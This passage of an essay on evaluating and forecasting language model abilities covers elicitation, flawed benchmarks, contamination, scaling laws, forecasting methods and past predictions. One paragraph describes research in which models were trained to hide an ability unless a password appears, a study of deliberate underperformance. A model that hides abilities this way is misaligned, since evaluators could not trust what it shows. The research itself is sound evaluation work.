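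Elicitation is the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that researchers use to bring out what a model can do. The AI Security Institute, the British government's body for AI safety testing, recommends it in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* to avoid underestimating models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found scores on certain tasks differed much more between elicitation methods than between versions of a model. The limit on how much a model can reason also matters. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

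A negative finding applies to a model with a particular prompt, set of tools and budget. It becomes stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability as researchers try more methods, especially ones that have found hidden abilities before. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested whether various elicitation methods could bring it out without the password. If a method usually finds these abilities, its failure to find a different one is more informative, although a deliberately hidden ability may not behave like one that nobody has noticed.

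There has to be some limit to blaming failures on poor elicitation, because otherwise no result could show that a model lacks an ability. The practical solution is to fix the elicitation effort in advance, along with the criterion. For instance, a test might allow five prompts, a calculator and a million tokens per problem.

### When the test is wrong

For a time, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of whether models can do the work of software engineers. It has 500 problems from 12 public programming projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and changes the code to fix the problem. It succeeds if the changed code passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after experts checked 1,699 older problems and removed the unfair ones. Three experts reviewed each problem.

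OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name would fail. Another problem's tests covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description.

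The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected because its model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those without inside knowledge and the rest are sound, the highest score a model could get honestly would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

Some models had been trained on information about the test problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning referred to the software release that had introduced a feature the tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. These results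 establish contamination, but not how many points it added to each model's score.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions, while others checked too little to catch incomplete ones. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

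The problems in FrontierMath were original and expert-reviewed, but many of them contained errors too. When the benchmark launched in 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version in June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 of the original 350 problems were corrected and 12 were removed, 42% in total.

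Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The faulty version was therefore still useful for comparing models, but it understated how much mathematics they could do. A forecast of when a model would reach 90% on it would have depended partly on the errors in its answer key.

### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

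*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024), a philosophy of science paper, distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's loss on new data falls as a power law of computation. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls.

The usual argument for connecting lower loss with ability is that a model can't memorise everything, so to predict new text well it has to compress what it has learned into general regularities. Eventually, the argument goes, these include a simulation of whatever produced the text. There is some evidence for this. Researchers found that a model trained on the board game Othello had built an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept such findings as partial support, but the findings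 don't establish that a lower loss will bring any particular ability.

An experiment could refute the weak hypothesis, for example by showing that the loss stops falling as computation increases. Testing it still requires someone to specify details such as the exponent, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin put between about 0.1 and 0.35. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.050 for language models, which is outside that range. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no experiment could refute the strong hypothesis in its current form, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model shows no new ability, a defender of the hypothesis can always expect one from the next model.

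Fixed criteria would solve part of this problem. Someone could predict that a model with ten times today's computation will solve 90% of a set of newly written problems, with stated prompts and a stated budget. If that prediction failed, it wouldn't refute the general hypothesis, since the ability might appear at twenty times the computation, or a different ability might appear first. Only a long record of such predictions could count heavily for or against the hypothesis. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register predictions before an experiment and use several metrics, including ones that don't create artificial jumps.

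Their other objection is about construct validity, and fixing a criterion in advance doesn't answer it. An IQ test works for people because their results on many kinds of reasoning task are correlated, which suggests a common underlying ability. Commentators have credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider such scores effectively meaningless because models' results don't show the same correlation. This is a serious problem for claims about general intelligence, but much less so for a claim such as "can prepare a payroll without errors", which can be tested by having the model do that work.

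### Moving the criterion

When a model meets a criterion, critics sometimes respond that the criterion was wrong, which can be an evasion. Suppose a sceptic agrees that scoring 95% on new five-digit sums would show that a model can add. The model scores 97%, and the sceptic then requires it to carry digits the way children do. The sceptic has added a condition that the model is unlikely to meet, without finding anything wrong with the original test.

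In other cases the critics are right. If the sums turn out to have been in the training data, the 97% was not good evidence, and the sceptic should ask for new ones. An objection is fair if it identifies a flaw that would matter whoever had taken the test, and if the critic will apply the new rule to every model and to people. Epoch's correction of FrontierMath meets this standard, because the errors were in the problems and the corrected set applied to all models.

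Enthusiasts can move a criterion too, by looking for flaws in a test only when a model fails it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had this bias because it covered only problems that o3 often failed. Such an audit can find correct solutions that the tests rejected, but it will mostly miss bad solutions that they accepted, so fixing the faults it finds will tend to raise scores. The contamination check examined whether passes were deserved, and the later audit of SWE-bench Pro covered both kinds of fault. A fair correction has to examine passes as carefully as failures, and whoever makes it should publish the new criterion before testing the next model.

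## Forecasting a task score from smaller models

A developer planning an expensive training run can usually predict the finished model's pretraining loss, but would rather know its score on a task such as school mathematics. If the score depends on the loss in a stable way, the developer can estimate that relationship from smaller models and use it to convert the predicted loss into a predicted score. Some researchers use a few general factors, estimated from many benchmarks, in place of the loss. Either forecast fails if the relationship changes between the small models and the large one, or if the small models score too low to reveal it.

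### From computation to loss to score

The usual method has two stages. The developer trains a ladder, which is a series of models that share a recipe and differ in how much computation they use. A power law fitted to their losses gives the expected loss of the planned model. The developer then fits a second curve, from loss to accuracy, to the same small models. It is normally an S-shaped logistic curve:

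accuracy = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L0)))

Here g is the score from guessing, L is the loss, L0 is the loss at which the score is halfway between guessing and perfect, and k sets how steep the curve is. Putting the planned model's predicted loss into this curve gives its predicted score. The loss can be measured on general text or on the task itself. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites Meta's work on Llama 3 as an example that uses task-specific losses.

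The second stage causes errors even when the first is perfect. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested logistic curves on 66 tasks, using the true loss at every point to be predicted. The curves still missed the score by an average of 3.56 percentage points. The error was about four times as large for models from unfamiliar families as for new runs from familiar families.

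Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested a longer extrapolation. They used saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from its first 80,000 training steps to forecast its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. On ten multiple-choice benchmarks, forecasts from a curve relating loss to accuracy were off by an average of 5.9 points, compared with 5.5 for a curve relating the amount of training directly to accuracy, without using loss.

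An error of five or six points is acceptable for some decisions. But these benchmarks are fairly easy, and forecasting is much harder when the small models still score near chance.

### Two tasks that look the same in small models

Suppose a developer knows the loss curve exactly:

L = 1.7 + (C/10^21)^(−0.15)

Tasks A and B both have four-option questions, so guessing gives a score of 25%. Both follow the logistic curve with k = 30 and differ only in the threshold L0, which is 2.0 for task A and 1.9 for task B.

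| Training computation | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.41 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 10^23 | 2.20 | 0.252 | 0.250 |
| 10^24 | 2.05 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 10^25 | 1.95 | 0.86 | 0.38 |

If the developer's largest model so far used 10^23 operations, no practical test can distinguish the two tasks. Their scores differ by 0.17 points, while chance moves a score on 1,000 questions by about 1.4 points either way. Distinguishing them with reasonable confidence would take roughly 260,000 questions. Yet a model with 100 times the computation will be good at one task and poor at the other. A threshold of 1.8 would fit the small models' scores equally well, but the large model would then score only 26%.

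The loss forecast is accurate here, so improving it wouldn't help. The developer could train a model with 10^24 operations, which would show a clear difference between the tasks, but this would take a tenth of the compute used for the final run. Even once the threshold is known, close to L0 an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by more than five points.

Something similar happens with real models. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Both models scored close to zero, so their scores barely constrained the curve. It predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%.

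### How often the trend holds

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. They found a close fit to a simple form, in which the score changes linearly with an exponential function of the loss, on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, as the loss fell, scores either got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat before climbing suddenly.

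The 39% depends partly on the form Lourie and colleagues chose. A task with a sudden climb could still follow a logistic curve, as tasks A and B do, although a forecaster with only the flat part couldn't use it. The figure also comes from a single set of models, and they limit their conclusion to current practice, since better ways of measuring and fitting might make more tasks predictable. The figure is good evidence that a forecaster has to check each task for a usable trend, but it doesn't mean that any given forecast has a 39% chance of being right.

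They also found that ordinary choices in setting up an experiment can change the trend. Two groups of researchers had trained models on some of the same text and tested them on ten of the same tasks. For CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one group's results rose and fell while the other's followed a clean trend. The groups differed in details such as the models' design and the number of answer options. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. For CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, which training text seemed better depended on whether the researchers measured the loss on web pages or on computer code.

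Differences in the mixture of training text also make forecasting harder. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss get about equal scores whatever their size, which is the main empirical support for the two-stage method. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models with the same design and the same sources of text, mixed in different proportions. At equal computation, the two series got different scores on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and on a set of hard BIG-bench tasks. Open models from different developers also got different scores at equal loss. These results are compatible with Du and colleagues' finding if the relationship between loss and score is specific to a training recipe. The forecast is then less reliable when a developer improves the recipe between the small models and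 the large one, as developers often want to.

A law fitted directly to computation can fail for the same reason. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) modelled scores as the product of a term for computation and a term for prompt length, so that neither can fully make up for a lack of the other. They fitted the law to twelve variants of two Llama 2 models from 2023, with an average error of 1.0 point on arithmetic, 3.7 on common-sense questions and 0.7 on translation. They then tested it on five other models. Its predictions were within about three points of Llama-2-70B's scores on all three tasks, but Google's Gemma-2-2B scored 26 points higher on common sense than predicted. The twelve variants contained only two substantially different amounts of training computation, so they provided little information about how scores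 change with computation.

Another objection, which Schaeffer and colleagues raised in 2024, is that a model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on how it spreads probability over the wrong options as well as on how much it gives the right one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option 30% and the wrong ones 25%, 25% and 20%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 40% but one of the wrong ones 45%, so it answers incorrectly. The larger model has a better loss on the correct answer but a lower score, and a forecaster who tracks only the probability of the correct answer would miss the drop.

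Over thousands of questions, many of these shifts will cancel out, which may be why the two-stage method is often only a few points off. They won't cancel if larger models consistently shift toward the same kind of wrong answer. This could happen on a test built around popular misconceptions, because a model that has learned more from human writing has also learned more of the misconceptions.

### Getting information from models that fail

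A smoother metric can reveal a measurable trend across small models, but the forecaster still has to convert that metric back into the task score. Some newer methods make the task easier until small models can do part of it. Others measure something more informative than the average loss.

Snell and colleagues proposed using fine-tuning for these forecasts in 2024. A small model that is only guessing may start to succeed after training on examples of the task, so with fine-tuning, scores begin to rise at smaller model sizes. van Adrichem and colleagues describe the method as fine-tuning a family of models on varying amounts of task data and fitting a law as a function of that amount. The forecaster then extends the law back to zero fine-tuning data to estimate where scores would begin to rise for ordinary models. The method reportedly works up to four times the computation of the largest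 model used in the fit. This range is useful but short, since in the worked example, four times 10^23 operations would bring task A only to 28%.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* describes a way to see much further ahead. The researchers give the model part of the solution and vary how much. In one version, they put the opening portion of a worked solution in the prompt. In another, they show the whole solution with a random share of its words hidden. The hint level H is zero on the original test and rises as the model gets more help. For nearly every model, accuracy rose smoothly with H, and more help had much the same effect as more computation. In its simplest form, the law they fit is:

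accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b1·c + b2·H + b3)))

Here c is the logarithm of the training computation, and b1, b2 and b3 are constants. (The full version adds a floor and a ceiling.) The small models' scores at many hint levels are enough to estimate all the constants. Setting H to zero then gives the forecast for a larger model without hints. This addresses the problem that small models score 25% on both task A and task B without help. If task B is further beyond their ability, they should need a bigger hint to start succeeding at it.

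The researchers tested this on Delphi, a series of open models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations, using the word problems in GSM8K. Without hints, models trained with up to 10^22 operations scored near zero. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%.

For the longest forecasts, they used a third kind of hint, which comes from a stronger "teacher" model that can see the solution. At each token, they add the teacher's preferences, weighted by H, to the small model's. Using models with at most 10^20 operations, they forecast the score of a model with 10^23, a thousand times as many, to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10^22 operations reduced the error only to 12 points. Across all the model families and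 benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

These results are impressive, but they have limits. The forecasts with a teacher depended on averaging several training runs at most sizes. With one run at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, which fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that luck can decide which runs succeed. Delphi was the only true ladder in the study, since the other families were released models that may differ in more than size. On the families and benchmarks shown in most detail, forecasts from the two prompt-based hints beat the standard curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. However, the researchers had picked cases where some models scored zero and others didn't, which is where a standard curve does worst. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem, so it can't work on unsolved problems.

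### Better signals than the average loss

Because the average loss can hide a rarely needed skill, Patel, Reddy and colleagues examine how a model predicts each token of an expert's solution. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the crucial step when given the expert's preceding steps. For each token, they record measures such as whether the expert's choice was among the model's top five predictions and how uncertain the prediction was. They average these measures in different ways, such as by giving rare tokens more weight, to produce 80 candidate signals.

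Combinations of these signals predicted how 18 models would rank on hard reasoning tests that were not used to choose the combinations. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text. In the OLMo-3-7B forecast, the average error fell from 5.9 points to 2.4.

Despite that average, the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it missed by 6.9 points, while the curve fitted to the amount of training was almost exactly right. Its advantage was that it never missed badly, whereas the worst miss was 13.1 points for forecasts from loss and 12.9 for forecasts from the amount of training. The signals can also carry over from small models to larger ones. In a separate test, Patel and colleagues used very small models to rank 25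 collections of training text by how well billion-parameter models would score after training on them. The best signal put more than 85% of the pairs in the right order, with about a hundred-thousandth of the larger models' training computation. But ranking training texts is easier than predicting a score, and the OLMo-3-7B forecast covers only later stages of one model's training. It remains unclear whether the same kind of curve holds across model sizes, and the researchers did not forecast scores on the hard reasoning tests.

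Ge, Xing and colleagues still predict the score from loss, but they learn how much weight to give each token. Using 550 examples and more than 50 open models, they learned the weights on the smaller models and tested them on the larger ones. The squared error was around 0.001, or a typical miss of about three points. They argue that models with equal loss can score differently because the average loss includes too many irrelevant tokens.

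Hu, Pan and colleagues replaced the fixed curve with a small neural network that predicts how a model's scores will develop. They trained it on the records of 144 earlier training runs on 66 tasks. Its inputs are the scores so far and the probabilities that the model assigns to each of about 256,000 tokens. After seeing the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted the scores in the remaining 80% with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the logistic curves, even though only the curves were given the true future losses.

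One of their comparisons bears directly on the two-stage method. They trained one version of the network with only the average token probability, which is closely related to the average loss, and another with past scores and no loss information. The version given the average did worse than the other on eight of ten standard benchmarks. Providing separate token probabilities helped on all ten. So the losses contain information about future scores, but averaging removes much of it.

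Hu and colleagues also had the network give a range for each forecast. Ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time did so 77.6% of the time. For most decisions, a well-calibrated range is more useful than a slightly more accurate single number. But the network needs data from the first fifth of the run it is forecasting, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one. It also learned from past runs, and there is no particular reason to expect it to predict a jump unlike any in those runs.

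### Forecasting from general factors

Training a ladder is expensive, and companies rarely release theirs. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues avoided the expense by using benchmark results from models that were already public, an approach they called observational scaling laws. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few underlying factors can account for many of the differences in scores. The method extracts these factors with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores along which models differ most. It then relates training computation to the factors, and the factors to the score on the target task. This lets researchers compare model families trained on different text. Ge and colleagues object that the factors depend heavily on which benchmarks are included, and that running a wide enough range of them is costly.

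The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces the factors to one by combining results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Each model has a position on the scale, and each benchmark has a logistic curve with its own difficulty and steepness. Epoch AI estimates all of these together in one statistical fit, so nobody has to decide by hand which benchmarks are hard. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

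To forecast a score with the index, a forecaster extends the trend in ECI and reads the expected score off the benchmark's curve. The trend has been fairly steady. Epoch AI finds that the best available model has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which use long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Models without such reasoning have gained only 6 a year. A forecaster who had expected all models to continue at the slower rate would have been 16 points short after two years, which is most of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A trend over time also combines the effects of more computation, better methods and better data, so a developer can't use it to predict what a particular run will achieve.

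A model's strengths don't always rise together, so a single number such as the ECI can't reproduce how models rank in every field. If they did, the model with the higher ECI would, apart from noise, do better on every benchmark. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. Epoch also calculates indexes for individual fields on the same scale. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

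A few points on the ECI scale can change a forecast substantially. Suppose a mathematics benchmark has its midpoint at 168 and a steepness of 0.3 per point. A model at 166 should score 35% and a model at 170 should score 65%. Astra's general score alone would have given the lower forecast, but its mathematics results point to the higher one.

Differences of two or three points could be noise, since Epoch's uncertainty range for a single model is often about that wide. But Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better on software than their general score would suggest. The shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to a point or less in two recent models, so such a profile can change as a developer's priorities change. The single factor is still a reasonable summary, because Astra and Fable 5.1 are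 both near the top in both fields. It can forecast roughly how capable the next model will be across benchmarks, but it is much less reliable for predicting which of two close competitors will be better at a given kind of work.

### What a forecast score leaves open

All of these methods forecast scores on existing tests. The CommonsenseQA results show that a test named for common sense may not reliably measure it. If a clean trend becomes irregular when researchers change the model's design and the number of answer choices, at least one of the two trends is a bad guide to whether models are gaining common sense.

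The way successes are counted also matters. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, both by how often each was right on average and by how many questions each got right at least once in several attempts. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.62 with five attempts and 0.05 with fifty, where 1 means the same order and 0 is what chance would give. With fifty attempts, someone who could perfectly forecast one of these scores would learn almost nothing about how the models rank on the other, though people would reasonably call either one a measure of ability.

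Models that score well on benchmarks may also do poorly at a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI, but none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Even an exact forecast of both ECI scores would not have been enough to tell whether either model could do the work.

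## The argument against naming abilities in advance, and the record so far

Even an exact forecast of a benchmark score covers only tasks that someone has already written down. Some researchers argue that nobody can name in advance the abilities a larger model will gain. Others have predicted specific abilities that larger models would gain and others that language models would never have, and several of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

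### Why the loss curve doesn't name abilities

The argument has three premises: a falling loss doesn't show which skills are improving, one named ability covers many skills that appear at different scales, and new training methods change how performance improves with scale.

The best-known defence of the premise about loss is *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They point out that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average hardly changes. They compare this to weather, which is harder to predict day by day than as a seasonal average.

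Their examples come from three families of models. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed below 30% on the multiple-choice exams in MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, but the 280-billion model scored 60%. Google's program-writing models improved very little across two orders of magnitude in size, but then the share of their programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% as the models doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters. All-or-nothing grading probably exaggerates some of these jumps, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued, though Du and colleagues found a threshold on MMLU even with a continuous metric.

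The same arithmetic results support the premise about ability names. The 13-billion-parameter model got about half of two-digit additions right, so whether a forecast that it "will be able to add" came true depended on the number of digits.

Knowledge of facts can be just as uneven. OpenAI researchers had reported that models with 100 million parameters answered "George Washington" whichever president they were asked for, and that only models with about 3 billion understood the order of the presidents. *larger language models may disappoint you*, by the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021), tested this by giving GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates and checking how highly they ranked each correct name before it appeared. The smaller models often ranked the right name in their top ten, but not first. Whether they knew the order therefore depends on whether the right name has to be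 the first guess.

Ganguli and colleagues noted in 2022 that fine-tuning gives models more capabilities and so makes their behaviour harder to predict. Reinforcement learning has since had a larger effect, and contributed to the faster rise in scores that began with the first reasoning models. A curve fitted to earlier models could not account for a method that nobody had used yet.

All three premises are well supported, but they show only that nobody can predict abilities from the loss curve alone. Forecasters can still use other evidence, such as how much of a worked solution a small model needs to see before it succeeds. The argument is strongest for abilities that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues tried using language models as recommendation systems, which suggest products or films, and were surprised that the models improved with scale despite having had very little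 explicit training data for the task. In 2020, most people would not have thought to forecast this ability.

### A sceptic's forecast and an enthusiast's reply

The blogger's main subject was a more ambitious claim, that scaling up models like GPT-3 would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can do. In the post, written in July 2021 and published unfinished that November, nost broke the enthusiasts' case into four steps:

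1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding computation and data.
2. The loss may keep falling until only the truly unpredictable part of text remains.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in human writing would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. The loss falls fast enough for an affordable increase in scale to make models noticeably smarter.

The blogger accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth. The abilities people care about might require 100 more orders of magnitude of computation, or depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure.

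Enthusiasts replied that scale had already made GPT-3 smarter than GPT-2, but nost thought the evidence was poor. A model may fail on a prompt because it misidentified the task. If a larger model then succeeds, it may be better at identifying the task but no better at doing it. On most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 did about as well from a prompt as BERT-Large did after fine-tuning, although BERT-Large was 500 times smaller. Another writer, janus, found similar evidence in experiments on translation from French. When GPT-3 failed without examples, its output often wasn't an attempt at translation, so the examples probably helped by making the request clear.

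The post forecast that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language and make fewer mistakes, but they wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would more often produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but they would remain weak at it compared with their other abilities, and "little will come of it". The post also predicted that skills would improve gradually, with GPT-3's arithmetic as the one known exception. By publication, nost had seen early BIG-bench results in which two of the four example tasks jumped at around 100 billion parameters, and added a note saying so.

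In the comments, janus, a self-described enthusiast, agreed that a model's accuracy at each step might improve smoothly but expected sudden gains on tasks with many steps, for the same reason that exact-match scores jump on long answers. Techniques for getting more out of a model also tend to be all or nothing, failing until the model is reliable enough. The point about steps was new to the blogger, who questioned how widely it applies, since ordinary writing also takes many steps but improves smoothly with scale, because one odd word doesn't ruin a paragraph. The jump should appear only on tasks where one mistake ruins the result, and only while the chance of a mistake is falling through a certain range.

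They also disagreed about reasoning. According to nost, people reason by generating a line of argument, checking it, and often discarding it, whereas GPT-3 could not take back what it had already written. Therefore, nost thought a language model would work better as part of a larger system that did the checking. But janus didn't see this as an objection, because the plan had always been to build something around the model.

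The post's forecast has been least accurate on reasoning, where models have improved a great deal and now solve most of the problems in FrontierMath. However, the post was about scaling up next-token prediction, and progress since 2024 has relied heavily on reinforcement learning and on long intermediate reasoning in which a model can abandon a bad attempt. Nobody has tested the original forecast, which would require a pretrained model of 2026 size without these additions.

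### Two extrapolations from the same data

GPT-3's developers published scores for eight model sizes on dozens of benchmarks. In 2020, two people made forecasts from these scores and reached quite different conclusions.

*Predictions for GPT-N*, a 2020 forum post, sorted the benchmarks by the shape of their curves, mostly by eye. It concluded that about half of the tested skills would probably not improve much in larger models. The curves that seemed to be levelling off included those for HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical problems) and Word in Context. It predicted that trivia and arithmetic, among other skills, would keep improving.

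Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories, rescaled each so that guessing scored zero and the best achievable result scored one, and plotted the scores against loss. He fitted S-shaped curves and straight lines, and considered the curves more plausible. He forecast that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times more computation. They would be somewhat surprising after a 100-fold increase, and were more likely than not after an increase of 100,000 or a million times. He did not expect such scores to be direct evidence that a model could make long-term plans or come up with new scientific ideas.

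Google's PaLM, which used about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3, provided a test in 2022. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden reported that its average score was right on the trend. Its scores for common sense and reading comprehension were also on the trends for those categories. PaLM scored above trend on SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests, and below trend on trivia questions, sentence completion and working out what a pronoun refers to. Finnveden warned against making too much of the average, because he had weighted the categories arbitrarily. He also found it slightly disappointing, because he would have expected two years of better methods to put PaLM above the old trend.

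He added GPT-4 in 2023, though he had to rely on an outside estimate of its training computation. Its average score was again on trend, but OpenAI had published results for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks, so his forecast about near-perfect scores on the whole set remains unchecked. On those four, GPT-4 did better than expected on school science questions, worse on pronoun questions and on reading questions that involve arithmetic, and about as expected on HellaSwag.

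The other post did less well. It had listed HellaSwag among the curves that were levelling off, but GPT-4's score matched Finnveden's rising curve. PaLM also beat chance on Word in Context. The post was partly right about sentence completion, where PaLM improved less than Finnveden had predicted.

One likely reason for the difference is the horizontal axis. *Predictions for GPT-N* plotted scores against model size, but OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the small ones. Finnveden explained that this makes small models look good compared with large ones, so the curves seem flatter than they would if each model had the right amount of data. A commenter on the other post also pointed out that accuracy can't exceed 100%, so every curve has to level off eventually.

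### Claims about understanding, agency and memory

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in January 2020 that GPT-2's knowledge was superficial and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. He supported this with prompts that the model had completed badly, including one about four plates with one cookie on each, for which it gave a total of 24. Eight months later he and a co-author published similar failures by GPT-3 and concluded that "you can never really trust what it says". He didn't say how long larger models would keep failing on these prompts, so readers have to judge his argument by the examples themselves.

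*My Bet*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the results of giving many of the same prompts to a later version of GPT-3. The model got between five and seven of nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strict the grading was, and four and a half of six from the second article. It now answered correctly that there were four cookies on the plates and that clothes left at the dry cleaner's were still there. It still failed to conclude that a broken bottle is empty after all the water has run out.

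This is good evidence that the later model was better, but the counts make the improvement look larger than it was. Marcus had picked the prompts because a model failed on them. If a model gets a certain kind of question right half the time, and someone asks it again only the questions it failed, it will get about half of them right without having improved. *My Bet* does not report rerunning the prompts on the older models. Its author, who graded the answers, had just bet a reader that larger image models would stop making similar mistakes, so he was not neutral.

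In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus acknowledged that many individual mistakes had disappeared but maintained that the underlying flaw remained. He attributed the remaining mistakes, including failures on easy word problems, to the lack of a "world model", an internal representation of how events unfold. Without a stated test for a world model, correcting mistakes cannot refute this claim. His warning about trust has held up better than his examples, since GPT-4 still invented facts.

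Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more precise claim in *Yann LeCun*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that no model trained only on text would know what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, because people learn such things by observing the world. Current chatbots answer that the object moves with the table, but the leading ones have also trained on images, so this doesn't strictly refute his claim. A later version of GPT-3 is closer to a fair test. Given the problem of getting a dining table through a doorway that was too narrow, it chose to take the legs off, whereas the original GPT-3 had sawn the door in half. That makes the claim look wrong, although a single answer proves little about physical understanding in general. In a later interview, summarised in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun used more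 demanding examples, such as learning to drive in 20 hours as a 17-year-old can.

In a 2020 forum discussion of scaling laws, one participant imagined a "GPT-6" that could predict text almost as well as a person. He suggested it might be like an articulate amnesiac with good short-term memory who makes things up. He said it would not be an agent, meaning a system that acts in pursuit of a goal, and that no trivial extension would enable it to plan long-term. Another participant replied that developers could fairly easily retrain it as an agent, or build it into a larger system that searches through possible actions.

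The description of the amnesiac fits GPT-4 well, because GPT-4 invents facts and can't learn from experience. But the second participant was closer to the truth about agents. Developers have turned text predictors into agents through further training and harnesses, and models can now fix bugs in large software projects. It is debatable whether this was a trivial extension, and neither participant had set a criterion for long-term planning. The doubts about planning may have been partly right, because the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work all fell short of what it expects of an employee.

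### How the forecasts went wrong

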